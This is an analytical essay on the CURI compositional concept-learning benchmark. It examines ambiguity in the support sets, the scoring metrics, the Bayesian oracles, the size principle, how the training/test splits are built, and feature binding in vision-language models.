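Hard negatives leave fewer alternative concepts, but twenty scenes can't rule out thousands. Some of Vedantam and colleagues' sample episodes show how much uncertainty can remain. In one, the target is "there is an object such that all the others are rubber and cyan". After seeing the whole support set, an ideal learner would still give 37% of the probability to a broader concept, in which all the others are cyan but only one of them has to be rubber. A negative example with a cyan rubber cube, a cyan metal cube and a red sphere would have ruled out the broader concept. In another episode, the target requires a red object among several at vertical position 7. The five most probable concepts have a combined probability of 88%, and none of them involves red.

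CURI deliberately leaves some ambiguity about which concept fits the support set, because it is meant to test reasoning under uncertainty. But if the query set doesn't separate the remaining candidate concepts either, a learner with the wrong concept can get full marks.

*Pix2Code* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case with a system that searches for a program to fit the labelled scenes. The target was "there is an object, and there are three other objects that are blue". The system returned "there are more than two blue objects", which classified every test scene correctly. The two concepts differ on a scene that contains three blue objects and nothing else, and none of the negative examples was such a scene. If colours and object numbers are evenly distributed, such a scene comes up about once in 2,000 random draws, so CURI's 990,000 scenes should include nearly 500.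 The mistake was noticed because the system's answer is a program that people can read. A prototypical network that made the same mistake would also have scored perfectly, but it would not have produced a written rule to inspect.

The same researchers then deliberately created a misleading support set, in a test they call CURI-Hans. The target concept was "all objects are metal and there is a cube". They coloured the support scenes cyan but left the query scenes in mixed colours. Both their system and the network from CURI did badly on the query set. After they removed "colour" and "cyan" from the words their system could use, it classified every query scene correctly.

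The paper gives two versions of the set-up. In the main text, every object in the support set is cyan, but in an appendix caption, only the objects in the positive scenes are. The caption's version explains the outcome better, because colour would then separate the positive scenes from the negative ones perfectly. If the negatives had been cyan too, the rule "all objects are cyan" would have fitted them as well, and their labels would have ruled it out.

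Removing the words prevents the system from learning any concept that involves colour, and someone has to know beforehand which property is misleading. One negative scene of cyan metal spheres would have ruled out the shortcut without either drawback. CURI-Hans is a single task, and ordinary CURI episodes are unlikely to contain the same shortcut, because they draw positives at random and five positives would rarely all be cyan. Photographs that people collect for a concept are not drawn at random, so they can more easily share a misleading property.

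### Near misses in photographs

Builders of photograph benchmarks have to decide for themselves which confusions to guard against, because there is no list of rival concepts to search. Bongard-HOI, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2022, tests concepts of human-object interaction (HOI). The positive and negative photographs in a puzzle show the same kind of object and differ only in the action. If the rule is "a person is performing a jump on a motorcycle", a learner that only recognises motorcycles can't tell the positive photographs from the negative ones. The best model that Jiang and colleagues tried scored 62%, compared with about 91% for untrained people and 50% for guessing.

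Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, later tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld. They also applied a method much like the prototypical network to the models' internal representations of the images. For Phi 3.5 Vision, a small model from 2024, this method was 84.0% accurate on Bongard-OpenWorld, compared with 59.0% for the model's own answers, and 71.9% accurate on Bongard-HOI, compared with 52.1%.

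Training a short sequence of added inputs, with the model's weights unchanged, raised accuracy to 94.2% on Bongard-OpenWorld but only to 63.2% on Bongard-HOI. Adjusting the weights brought accuracy on Bongard-HOI to 78.6%. Vompa and colleagues conclude that the model could already compare single concepts, but its weights had to change for it to reason about relations.

Matched objects would produce the same pattern, because overall similarity between pictures does little to separate the two sides when both show motorcycles. But the two benchmarks also differ in their concepts and image sources, so we can't attribute the 12-point difference between the averaging scores to the negatives alone. A cleaner test would keep the positive photographs in each Bongard-HOI puzzle and replace the negatives with random ones, as Vedantam and colleagues did with CURI's scenes.

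## How performance is scored against ideal learners

CURI gives each learner two scores, which can differ by about 60 points for the same network on the same test. Vedantam and colleagues compare both scores with those of two ideal learners, one that knows the held-out concepts and one that does not. The gap between the ideal learners' scores is meant to measure how much composition a test requires.

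### Balanced accuracy and mean average precision

Balanced accuracy is the average of a learner's accuracy on positive scenes and its accuracy on negative scenes. It uses only the query set, which usually has 5 positive and 20 negative scenes. A learner that calls every scene in such a set negative is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% on positive scenes and 100% on negative scenes.

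With only about 25 query scenes, a learner can score perfectly without having grasped the concept. For this reason Vedantam and colleagues added mean average precision (mAP), which they compute as follows:

1. After seeing the support set, the learner gives a score to each scene in a pool of 44,787, three for each of the 14,929 concepts.
2. The evaluation sorts the pool from the highest score to the lowest.
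3. It goes down the list, and at each scene that really fits the concept it records the precision, which is the share of scenes so far that fit.
4. The average of these values is the episode's average precision, and the mean over all test episodes is the mAP.

For example, if two scenes in the pool fit the concept and a learner ranks them first and fourth, the precision values are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. The score depends only on the order, so it needs no cut-off between "positive" and "negative".

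Balanced accuracy and average precision differ widely for a learner that mistakes "all objects are blue and have the same size" for "all objects are blue". With random negatives, its balanced accuracy is, as before, about 99.9%. But if colours, sizes and object numbers are evenly distributed, a pool of this size contains about 200 scenes with only blue objects, and the objects are all the same size in only about 93 of them. The learner can't tell these 93 from the other all-blue scenes, so its average precision is about 47%.

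The two scores also diverge because positive examples are rare. Suppose that 5% of a pool of 2,000 scenes fit the concept, and that a classifier correctly classifies 75% of both the positives and the negatives. It accepts 75 of the 100 positives but also 475 of the 1,900 negatives, so its precision is 75 out of 550, or about 14%. If it gave only yes-or-no answers, and the accepted scenes were ranked above the rejected ones with random order within each group, its average precision would be about 12%.

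Results were similar on the split that holds out every concept mentioning purple, cyan or yellow, where networks that received images or symbolic lists had about 75% balanced accuracy and about 15% mAP. The match is only rough, because the query scenes included near misses, the pool was different, and the networks' scores were graded. But it shows that a learner can have 75% balanced accuracy even when most of the scenes it lists as likely examples are wrong.

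The share of true examples has a large effect on precision even when the classifier stays the same:

| Share of scenes that fit the concept | Precision of a classifier that is right on 75% of each kind |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 3% |

CURI's filter allows concepts that are true of up to 10% of scenes, including far rarer ones. If the held-out concepts in one split are rarer than those in another, an equally good learner will have a lower mAP on the first split, but not a lower balanced accuracy.

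### The two oracles

The ideal learners are Bayesian. They start with a probability for each concept on a list, use the support set to update these probabilities, and then let every remaining concept vote on the query scene. Vedantam and colleagues call them the strong oracle and the weak oracle. For an oracle $\Omega$, the probability that scene $u$ has label $y$ (positive or negative) after a support set $D$ is

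$$
p_\Omega(y \mid u, D) = \sum_{h \in H_\Omega} p_\Omega(y \mid h, u)\; p_\Omega(h \mid D)
$$

The sum runs over the oracle's list of concepts, $H_\Omega$. The first factor is 1 if concept $h$ gives scene $u$ the label $y$, and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability of the concept given the support set, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$
p_\Omega(h \mid D) \propto p_\Omega(h)\; p(y_1, \dots, y_N \mid h;\, u_1, \dots, u_N)
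$$

Here $p_\Omega(h)$ is the prior, which favours short concepts, and the last factor is the likelihood, the probability of the support labels if $h$ is the true concept. Each program labels scenes deterministically, so the likelihood is 1 if $h$ matches all the support labels and 0 otherwise.

The oracles differ only in their lists of concepts. The strong oracle's list contains the training and test concepts, while the weak oracle's contains only the training concepts. Both evaluate programs on the symbolic description of a scene, so neither makes perception errors. The compositionality gap is the strong oracle's score minus the weak oracle's score on the held-out concepts, in either metric. Vedantam and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks lacked an objective way to compare the difficulty of different splits.

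In a simplified example with two concepts, the training concept is "all objects are purple", with a weight of 0.37. The held-out concept, which is the true one, is "all objects are purple and rubber", with a weight of 0.14. Dividing each weight by their total gives prior probabilities of 73% and 27%. In the support set, the five positive scenes contain only purple rubber objects, and each of the 20 random negatives includes an object that isn't purple. Both concepts fit every label, so the strong oracle's probabilities stay at 73% and 27%. The weak oracle includes only the training concept, so it assigns that concept 100%.

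| Query scene | True label | Strong oracle's probability of "positive" | Weak oracle's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two purple rubber cubes | positive | 100% | 100% |
| Two purple metal cubes | negative | 73% | 100% |
| Two red rubber cubes | negative | 0% | 0% |

With a cut-off at one half, both oracles wrongly accept the purple metal cubes, so their accuracy is the same and the compositionality gap in accuracy is zero. The held-out concept changes only the strength of the oracle's belief, which affects how it ranks scenes and therefore its mAP. The strong oracle ranks every purple rubber scene above every purple metal one, so its average precision is 100%. The weak oracle ties them. If properties are evenly distributed, about 23% of the scenes with only purple objects are also all rubber, so its average precision is about 23% and the gap in mAP is about 77 points.

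### When no training concept fits

Adding a near miss to the support set, a scene of purple metal objects labelled negative, rules out "all objects are purple". The strong oracle then gives 100% to the true concept and classifies everything correctly. The weak oracle has no concept left, so every term in its sum is zero, and turning the weights into probabilities would mean dividing zero by zero. Twenty random negatives would include a scene of purple objects that aren't all rubber only about 7% of the time, but the procedure for hard negatives searches for such scenes.

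Vedantam and colleagues don't specify what the weak oracle predicts in this situation, and the choice affects the gap. If it gave every scene the same probability, its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its average precision would be about equal to the share of positives in the pool, which here is 0.1%. If it ignored the support set and predicted from the prior, in this miniature version it would return to "all objects are purple", with an average precision of 23%. It could also allow for errors in the labels. The learner modelled in *Logical word learning*, which infers the meanings of kinship words, assumes that any example may be due to chance, so one contradiction makes a concept less likely without ruling it out. With a small error rate, the weak oracle would use the training concepts that mislabel the fewest support scenes. The miniature gap in mAP is about 100 points under the first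 choice and 77 under the other two.

In the full benchmark, the weak oracle has thousands of training concepts, and often one of them will fit the support set. Cases where none fits should be most common when the held-out concepts use a word that no training concept contains. For example, a support set for "all objects are purple" may include near misses whose objects are all cyan. No training concept names either colour, so one could separate the two only through some accidental feature of the scenes. If the weak oracle has no fallback in these cases, a network can beat it very easily. A weak oracle that used its closest training concept instead would be harder to beat.

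### The size of the gaps

Vedantam and colleagues give numbers for three of the tests, using hard negatives:

| Test concepts | Compositionality gap in mAP | Compositionality gap in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention purple, cyan or yellow | 86.5 points | 34.0 points |
| Certain combinations of a property and a count | 34.4 points | 14.2 points |
| The same concepts as in training | 0 | 0 |

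The gap is zero by definition when the two oracles have the same list. It is largest for the splits that hold out a whole colour or shape, and both metrics rank the splits in the same order. In the two tests with a gap, the mAP gap is about two and a half times the accuracy gap, partly because the scales differ. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the accuracy gap can hardly exceed 50 points, while the mAP gap can approach 100.

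Because no score can exceed 100%, the gaps between the oracles also limit their scores. On the colour split, the weak oracle had at most 13.5% mAP and 66.0% accuracy, and the strong oracle had at least 86.5% mAP. The network with the best mAP on that split scored 15.9% mAP and 76.3% accuracy, so it closed at least 30% of the gap between the oracles in accuracy and between 3% and 18% in mAP. Either figure could correctly be reported as the network's progress towards ideal composition. The mAP figure is the better guide to whether the network identified the concept, because a network can gain a lot of accuracy by rejecting scenes that aren't even close to matching the concept.

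### Is one split simply more ambiguous than another?

A split could also be hard because its support sets leave more concepts open, and this would lower every learner's score whether or not the test concepts were new. Vedantam and colleagues checked for this with the strong oracle's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. If the oracle gives a scene probability $p$ of being positive, the entropy is

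$$
-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)
$$

The entropy is 0 when the oracle is certain and peaks at 0.69 when $p$ is one half. In the miniature version, the purple metal scene, with $p$ at 73%, has an entropy of 0.58, and the other two scenes have an entropy of 0. The average entropy over test episodes was similar for all the splits, so Vedantam and colleagues conclude that any difference in a model's performance between splits must come from composition and extrapolation.

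The check answers the worry about ambiguity, but the conclusion is too strong. The held-out concepts could also differ between splits in how rare they are, which affects mAP (see the precision table), and in which properties a network has to recognise. The second difference doesn't affect the strong oracle, because it reads the properties directly. A network that receives images has to learn to recognise those properties, and may make more errors on material than on position.

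### Shortfalls that have nothing to do with composition

One of CURI's tests uses new episodes but the same concepts as in training, so a learner that had memorised every training concept could match the strong oracle without composing anything new. The best network scored only 63.9% mAP. The strong oracle scored at least 86.5% on the colour split, and support sets are about equally ambiguous across splits, so the network was probably more than 20 points short of the ideal on concepts it had already practised. Its inputs were symbolic lists, so visual errors can't explain the gap. Vedantam and colleagues attribute it to the network's failure to weigh all the training concepts that fit the support set, as an ideal learner would.

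When the test concepts were new ones chosen at random, the same network scored 60.7%, about three points lower. Most of its gap from the strong oracle on new concepts therefore seems unrelated to their being new. A fairer estimate of how much composition lowers the score would compare the network's results on new concepts with its own results on repeated ones, ideally matched for frequency and length. Comparing it with the strong oracle alone attributes every weakness of the network to composition.

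The same problem complicates comparisons with the weak oracle, including the networks' failure to reach it on the counting split. The weak oracle can't compose, but it evaluates thousands of programs without error and knows the prior. The best network's mAP on that split was 57.4%, and the weak oracle's was at most 65.6%. The gap of at most about 8 points is smaller than the network's probable shortfall on familiar concepts. The network could therefore have handled new counts quite well and still scored below the weak oracle because it weighs evidence badly.

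A network can also beat the weak oracle without composing anything. If the held-out concept is "all objects are purple", the weak oracle has no concept involving purple. A prototypical network has seen purple objects in its training scenes, although no training concept involved the colour, and its embedding may well separate purple from red and blue. Its positive prototype will then be strongly purple, and other purple scenes will get high scores through similarity alone, without any rule. This may account for some of the networks' lead in accuracy on the colour split. The weak oracle makes ideal use of a fixed list of concepts, but many learners that generalise by similarity will do better when no concept on the list fits.

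### What the strong oracle is given

The strong oracle is meant to represent a learner that has worked out the concept language and can extend it to new combinations, but its formula includes no grammar and no step that builds a concept from parts. It has the held-out concepts because the researchers put them on its list. A learner that had discovered the grammar would have to consider many more programs, including those the filter removed for being true too often and those longer than any in the sample. It would spread probability over more concepts, so its predictions would be less confident than the strong oracle's. A network that had learned the grammar perfectly might therefore still score lower than the oracle.

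The strong oracle also lacks some information it could use. Its prior covers both training and test concepts, but on the splits with held-out concepts, every target in the test episodes is a held-out concept. In the miniature version, the oracle gives 73% probability to "all objects are purple", which could never be the answer in a test episode. A learner that knew every target was held out could rule out that concept and be right immediately. It seems reasonable to withhold this information, since a test-taker wouldn't normally have it, but it means that the strong oracle's score isn't the highest possible.

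The sample episodes also suggest that the oracles in the experiments favoured short concepts more than the published weight implies. In one episode, the program for "all objects are purple" is about 2,100 times as probable as the program for "all objects are purple and at least one is metal". The second program is five symbols longer, which should make it only 2.7 times less likely under the published weight. Some programs of equal length also differ in probability by a factor of almost exactly two or three. Both patterns would appear if the calculation counted a program once for each time the grammar had generated it. Random sampling repeats short programs far more often than long ones, so this would add to their probability. Whatever the cause, oracles rebuilt from the published weight would probably give different gaps.

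### The size principle

Suppose a friend is thinking of a set of numbers and gives 20, 40 and 80 as examples. Both "multiples of ten" and "even numbers" fit. But if the friend picked the examples at random from the set, "multiples of ten" is a better guess, since three random even numbers would rarely all end in zero. This is an example of the size principle, which says that each example drawn at random from a concept is stronger evidence for a narrow concept that fits it than for a broad one.

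Whether the principle applies depends on where the examples come from. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, set out the two standard assumptions. Under strong sampling, the examples come from the true concept, and the odds between two concepts that fit an example are multiplied by the ratio of their sizes, in favour of the smaller one. Under weak sampling, the examples arise without regard to the concept, so the only question is whether a concept is consistent with them, and the odds between two consistent concepts don't change. (The words "strong" and "weak" have nothing to do with the two oracles.)

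The two assumptions can give very different likelihoods. In an example from *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, a teacher randomly draws two animals from a list of those that produce a certain substance, and gets a dog and a wolf. This pair is almost 20,000 times as likely if the list contains 36 canine species as it is if the list contains 5,000 mammals. Under weak sampling, the pair would be equally likely with either list.

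The CURI oracles use a weak-sampling likelihood. This is the probability of the labels given the scenes, and it equals 1 for every concept that gets the labels right, however broad the concept is. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* likewise counts a model as weak sampling if it learns purely from the labels and makes no assumption about how the examples were generated. But CURI builds each episode by drawing the five positive scenes at random from the scenes that fit the target. Navarro and colleagues point out that strong sampling is the correct assumption when every member of a category is equally likely to appear and the draws are independent, which is very nearly the case here.

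With random negatives, the correction is simple. If concepts $h_1$ and $h_2$ both get all the labels right, and $|h|$ is the number of scenes in the collection that fit a concept, the odds should be

$$
\frac{p(h_1 \mid D)}{p(h_2 \mid D)} = \left(\frac{|h_2|}{|h_1|}\right)^{5} \times \frac{p(h_1)}{p(h_2)}
$$

The exponent is five because five scenes come from the concept. The other 20 come from the whole collection whichever concept is true, so they add no factor, even if some of them are positive. With hard negatives, the exact formula is more complicated because the target concept also influences which near misses the procedure picks, so that choice is evidence too.

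The omission is odd because the introduction to the CURI paper uses this preference to explain what the benchmark tests. Its example has two candidate concepts that both require all objects to be blue. The narrow one also requires every object's horizontal position to be greater than its vertical position, while the broad one requires this of at least one object. Vedantam and colleagues write that people put more weight on the narrow concept when both fit, and that a fully successful model would do the same. They illustrate this with a network that got the example right.

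By the published formula, the strong oracle would not prefer the narrow concept to the broad one. Both take eleven symbols to write, so they have the same prior weight and end up equally probable if both get every label right. If positions were evenly spread, the broad concept would be true of about four times as many scenes as the narrow one. After five positive examples, a learner with the preference described in the introduction would then favour the narrow concept by roughly a thousand to one. CURI's positions aren't evenly spread, so the real figure will be different.

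The effect is smaller when two concepts are closer in size. In the sample episode with cyan rubber objects, the broader rule with 37% of the probability is true of about 1.2 times as many scenes as the target, if properties are evenly distributed. Raising this ratio to the fifth power gives a factor of about 2.6, which would lower the rule's probability to about 19%.

The omission matters more with random negatives than with hard ones, because random negatives often fail to rule out broader competing concepts. Correcting it should improve the strong oracle's predictions on average, but it would also help the weak oracle whenever some training concept fits the examples, so it isn't clear whether the compositionality gap would grow or shrink.

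People don't follow the size principle exactly. In two experiments on simple generalisation tasks, Navarro and colleagues found that most people behaved as if they assumed a mixture of strong and weak sampling, with large differences between people. They suggest this is sensible in everyday life, where examples are often related. For example, someone who has tried four Australian beers of similar strength shouldn't treat them as four independent draws from all the beers in the world. In CURI the sampling procedure is known, so there is no similar reason to discount the evidence. If researchers compared people with the oracle on CURI episodes, people who favoured narrow concepts could appear to depart from the ideal even though they were reasoning correctly about how the scenes were chosen.

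The strong oracle in CURI is ideal only in a limited sense. It makes the best predictions for a learner that perceives scenes perfectly, has a complete list of the concepts with their prior weights, and assumes that the scenes were chosen without regard to the concept. The last assumption is false in CURI, because the positives in its training episodes come from the target concept. A network can learn this, since training rewards it for using any regularity that improves its predictions. A good enough network could therefore score higher than the strong oracle, at least on familiar concepts. None of the networks in the original experiments came close, so the issue didn't affect their ranking. It would matter for a stronger model, because matching the strong oracle's score would not show that the model had used all the evidence in the support set.

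## What is held out between training and test

A good score on new concepts means little unless we know how they differ from the training concepts. Vedantam and colleagues made CURI's nine splits from the same grammar, scenes and 14,929 concepts, but divided the concepts between training and test differently in each.

### CURI's nine splits

The table below shows results on all nine splits for the relation network, which had the best average score in the original experiments. A relation network applies one small subnetwork to every pair of objects in a scene, averages the results, and uses another subnetwork to turn the average into a single point. Here it received each scene as a schema, a symbolic list of the objects and their properties. Vedantam and colleagues trained it from scratch three times for every split.

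The scores are mean average precision (mAP) in per cent, with hard negatives. Most of the concept counts come from Wüst and colleagues, who ran their program-searching system Pix2Code on CURI. "IID" stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual machine-learning assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution.

| Split | What training lacks | Ability the split should test | Test concepts | mAP |
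|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance IID | Nothing, since only the episodes are new | Learning a practised concept from new examples | 14,929 | 63.9 |
| Concept IID | Concepts chosen at random | Learning new concepts of the same general kind | 8,389 | 60.7 |
| Counting | Certain pairs of a property and a number, such as "exactly 3 squares" | Applying a known number to a new property | 47 | 57.4 |
| Intrinsic | Green with metal or rubber, red with metal, purple or cyan with rubber | Treating colour and material as separate | 283 | 55.1 |
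| Extrinsic | Certain pairs of a colour and a position, such as grey with 7 or red with 1 | Treating colour and position as separate | 750 | 59.8 |
| Boolean | Green with "and" or "or", red with "or", purple or cyan with "and" | Applying a known logical word to a new property | 2,565 | 51.1 |
| Complexity | Concepts longer than about ten symbols | Productivity | 8,363 | 52.8 |
| Binding (colour) | Purple, cyan and yellow | Applying a known rule to a new value | 2,590 | 15.3 |
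| Binding (shape) | Cylinder | Applying a known rule to a new value | 1,484 | 30.4 |

The network lost about 3 points when the concepts were new but chosen at random. It lost 4 to 13 points when the split held out long concepts or particular pairs of words, and most of its score when the split held out a whole word.

These drops in score don't measure novelty alone, because the test concepts differ in other ways too. On colour and position, the network's balanced accuracy was 90.3%, higher than its 87.9% on the concepts it was trained on. Novelty is unlikely to have raised accuracy, so the colour-and-position concepts are probably easier, and the small drop in mAP may understate the effect of novelty. One control would be to take the network trained on every concept and compare its score on just these 750 with that of the network that never saw them. The published tables don't include this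 comparison.

The splits that hold out pairs of words are also narrower than their names suggest. Facebook Research's *Productive Concept Learning with the CURI Dataset*, the code page for the benchmark, labels them "Color Count", "Color Material", "Color Location" and "Color Boolean", and every pair on the published lists includes a colour. These four splits would therefore not detect a network that can recombine colours with anything but fails to combine a new shape with a new size.

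The code page also lists a tenth split, "Comp", which the paper doesn't report. Wüst and colleagues take a median over eight splits, including Comp, which has 2,402 test concepts. Their median is therefore not comparable with the paper's overall average, which covers the nine splits in the table.

### Words that occur together

Most of the splits assign a concept to training or test by checking whether its program contains certain words. For example, a concept goes into the Boolean test set if its program contains both "red" and "or", wherever the two words appear.

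| Concept | What "or" joins | Is red newly combined with "or"? | Where the split puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects are red, and there is a cube | (no "or") | no | training |
| All objects are red, or all objects are cubes | red and cube | yes | test |
| All objects are red, and there is a metal object or a sphere | metal and sphere | no | test |

Every pairing of a property with a logical word in the last concept also appears in training, where some concepts join red to something with "and" and others join metal or spheres to something with "or". The concept is in the test set only because its program contains both "and" and "or".

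This broad rule keeps out of training every concept that really applies "or" to red. But the test score then averages over two kinds of concept, and Vedantam and colleagues don't report how many belong to each. A network could gain points on concepts like the last one without being able to apply a familiar operation to a new property.

The Boolean list pairs green with both "and" and "or", so no training concept joins green to anything else with either word. Green therefore appears only in simple concepts during training, whereas red also appears in compound ones. The colour-and-material list pairs green with both materials, so the synonym problem described earlier, in which "rubber" and "not metal" fall on opposite sides of the split, doesn't arise for green. Vedantam and colleagues could have avoided the problem for purple, cyan and red in the same way. The main paper gives red with rubber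 as its example of a held-out pair, but the list in the appendix has red with metal.

The colour-and-position split can also hold out concepts that don't pair a listed colour with its listed position, because the numbers 1, 2 and 3 serve as both positions and counts. A concept goes into the test set if it contains a listed colour, the number listed with it and a function that looks up positions. "Exactly three objects are purple, and some object has vertical position 8" meets these conditions for purple with position 3, although the 3 is a count.

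#### Counting

Vedantam and colleagues don't list the pairs held out in the counting split. Wüst and colleagues found only 47 concepts in its test set, and some other counting concepts remain in training. With 20,000 test episodes, each of the 47 appears more than 400 times on average, so the score thoroughly measures performance on very few concepts.

The relation network's standard deviation over three training runs was 4.8 points on this split and never above 1.5 on the other eight. All three runs used the same 47 concepts, so the 4.8 points don't include uncertainty from the choice of concepts. A different 47 might have given a quite different average.

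Architecture also mattered. A transformer with the same schema inputs scored 57.9% on colour and material, almost 3 points above the relation network, but only 40.7% on counting, almost 17 points below it. Vedantam and colleagues suggest that transformers may be weak at counting, but 47 concepts are limited evidence for this.

#### Length

The main paper and its appendix give different cut-offs for the complexity split. Training includes concepts of up to ten symbols in the main paper, but only those with fewer than ten in the appendix.

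The difference matters because, in the notation described earlier, a concept that joins two conditions with "and" or "or" needs at least ten symbols. For example, "there is a blue object and all the others are cubes" has exactly ten. If training goes up to ten symbols, it includes the simplest compounds, and the test has longer ones. If training stops at nine, the network has to use "and" and "or" for the first time in the test, which would make a score of 52.8% far more impressive.

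Either way, the split is a mild test of productivity. Shorter concepts come up more often in episodes, an eleven-symbol concept about six times as often as a twenty-symbol one. A network could therefore do fairly well by handling concepts only slightly longer than those it trained on, whereas productivity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense extends to concepts of any length.

### Binding

In the colour-binding split, purple, cyan and yellow objects still appear in training scenes, but no training concept names these colours. When the concept is "all objects are blue", a purple, cyan or yellow cube makes a scene negative. Training therefore does little to make the network distinguish the three colours, and its embedding may place them close together. At test, "all objects are purple" requires the network to distinguish them.

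Training still requires a network to distinguish purple from cyan for some concepts, because the grammar allows concepts that compare colours without naming them. One example is "there is an object whose colour exactly three objects share".

Vedantam and colleagues want to test what they call variable binding, the ability to treat "all objects are blue" as an instance of "all objects are C", where C can be any colour. A learner with this ability would handle purple as easily as blue. None of the networks came close to doing this, and all eight combinations of architecture and input that used images or schemas scored between 13.5% and 15.9% mAP.

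A low score can have two causes, which the split doesn't distinguish. The network may lack a general rule that applies to any colour, or it may have such a rule but no distinct representation of purple to use in it. One way to find out would be to train a simple classifier on the network's embeddings to distinguish purple objects from cyan ones. If the classifier succeeds, the network does represent purple distinctly, so the problem is with the rule.

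The difficulty also depends on the learner. Pix2Code scored 79.0% balanced accuracy on colour binding, better than its 71.5% on random concepts, because its programming language has an entry for every colour from the start. Holding out "purple" in training therefore has little effect on such a system.

Wüst and colleagues also retrained the original networks as a baseline, and the best of them scored 69.9% on colour binding and 66.7% on random concepts. These scores don't show that networks handle new colours well, because the baseline trained for only 1,000 steps. The original experiments trained for 1 million steps, and balanced accuracy was about 75% on colour binding and about 87% on random concepts. A network that has learned little scores poorly even on an easier split, so similar scores across splits don't show that a learner can compose.

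#### Why shape is easier than colour

The relation network scored twice as high on shape binding as on colour binding. One possible reason is that CURI has only three shapes. An object that is neither a cube nor a sphere must be a cylinder, so the training vocabulary can express "all objects are cylinders" as "no object is a cube or a sphere". Purple cannot be expressed this way, because excluding the five colours that training concepts name leaves cyan and yellow as well as purple.

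Some test concepts are also rarer than others, which affects mAP. If properties and object numbers are evenly distributed, "all objects are cylinders" is true of about 4% of scenes and "all objects are purple" of less than 0.5%. We therefore can't compare the two scores to determine whether networks are better at extending rules to new shapes than to new colours.

#### Which features belong to which object

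In cognitive science, binding usually means representing which features belong to the same object. A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere. The binding problem is that an observer has to represent which colour goes with which shape to tell the scenes apart.

A network can fail at this if, for example, it represents each object by four numbers, which record whether the object is red, blue, a cube and a sphere, and represents a scene by averaging its objects' numbers.

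| Scene | One object | The other object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Blue cube and red sphere | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |

The averages are identical, so nothing the network does afterwards can separate the scenes. A fifth number that is 1 only for red cubes would solve the problem, because its average would be ½ in one scene and 0 in the other. But a network that relied on such numbers would need one for every combination that might matter. CURI's colours, shapes, materials and sizes alone make 96 kinds of object, and training would do little to develop the number for a combination that was never needed.

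No CURI split isolates this ability. The simplest concept that requires it would be something like "there is a red cube". If properties and object numbers are evenly distributed, this is true of about 14% of scenes, so CURI's 10% limit excludes it. More specific concepts are allowed, such as "there is a small red cube", which is true of about 7%.

The colour-and-position split mixes concepts that require binding with concepts that don't. Grey with position 7 is on its list, so its test set can include both "there is a grey object at horizontal position 7" and "all objects are grey, and one of them is at horizontal position 7". Only the first requires the network to match a colour with a place, because in the second every object is grey. Likewise, "all objects are purple and rubber" in the colour-and-material split doesn't require binding, because the network can't attach a feature to the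 wrong object when every object has both features.

A direct test would take a positive scene, swap the colours of two objects so that the concept no longer applies, and use the result as a negative. CURI's procedure for hard negatives could produce such a scene if a rival concept happened to fit it, but it doesn't specifically generate swaps.

#### Keeping track of the same object

Research on rules uses "variable binding" in another sense, to mean making sure that a variable stands for the same object wherever it appears. The earlier program for "there is a blue object and all the others are squares" depends on this because its two conditions share one $x$.

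*Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction* (Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi, 2017) studies binding in roughly this sense. Its model learns rules by inferring which programs with symbolic variables could explain a set of examples. People were also shown training items and asked which test items belonged to the same concept, and the model's generalisations closely matched theirs.

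CURI has many concepts that use $S_{-x}$, the set of all objects except $x$, but no split separates them from the rest. The complexity split comes closest, but only because a concept with one condition on $x$ and another on the remaining objects needs at least ten symbols. Training therefore contains only the shortest of these concepts, or none, depending on the cut-off. But most of the test set consists of other long concepts, so the score on this split is a weak measure of this kind of binding.

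### Binding failures in vision-language models

The binding problem has become a common explanation for why vision-language models have trouble with scenes of several objects. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) illustrates it by contrasting a red square and a blue circle with a blue square and a red circle. The paper reports that these models keep objects apart with a kind of index based on location, regardless of what the objects look like, and that binding errors can be traced to failures of this index.

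Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the source of the errors in the way models represent objects. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, pictures of single coloured shapes and measured how similar its internal representations were. They compared the results with two ideal patterns:

- In a conjunctive code, each combination has its own representation, so a red square is as different from a red circle as it is from a blue circle.
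- In a compositional code, objects that share one feature are partly alike, so a red square is closer to a red circle than to a blue one.

The model's pattern correlated at 0.93 with the compositional ideal and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. In a second experiment, the model had to find a target such as a green T among other letters. It attended mainly to letters that shared one feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts.

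Haputhanthri and colleagues connect this to a theory of human vision in which reusable parts cause the binding problem. If red squares and red circles share a representation of red, processing them at the same time causes interference, which people avoid by attending to objects one at a time.

A code with reusable parts helps a learner handle a new combination of features, such as purple and rubber, but it also makes objects within a scene easier to confuse. A model that can't keep track of which object has which feature could therefore score high on a benchmark that tests only new combinations.

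Haputhanthri and colleagues also studied a remedy in which a model writes down each object's coordinates before it answers. In Molmo-7B, which was already trained to do this, attention moved from object to object along with the coordinates. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates, so the attention was helping to produce the answer. They then trained other models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write coordinates before answering. This eliminated binding errors on their tasks and helped the models with scenes unlike those in training.

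*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures how much information about binding a model's representation contains. Many vision models condense an image into one summary vector, and this vector held less than half of the binding information in a scene with several objects. The part it held had a largely quadratic structure, which fits the calculation above, where the extra number for "red cube" is the product of the numbers for "red" and "cube".

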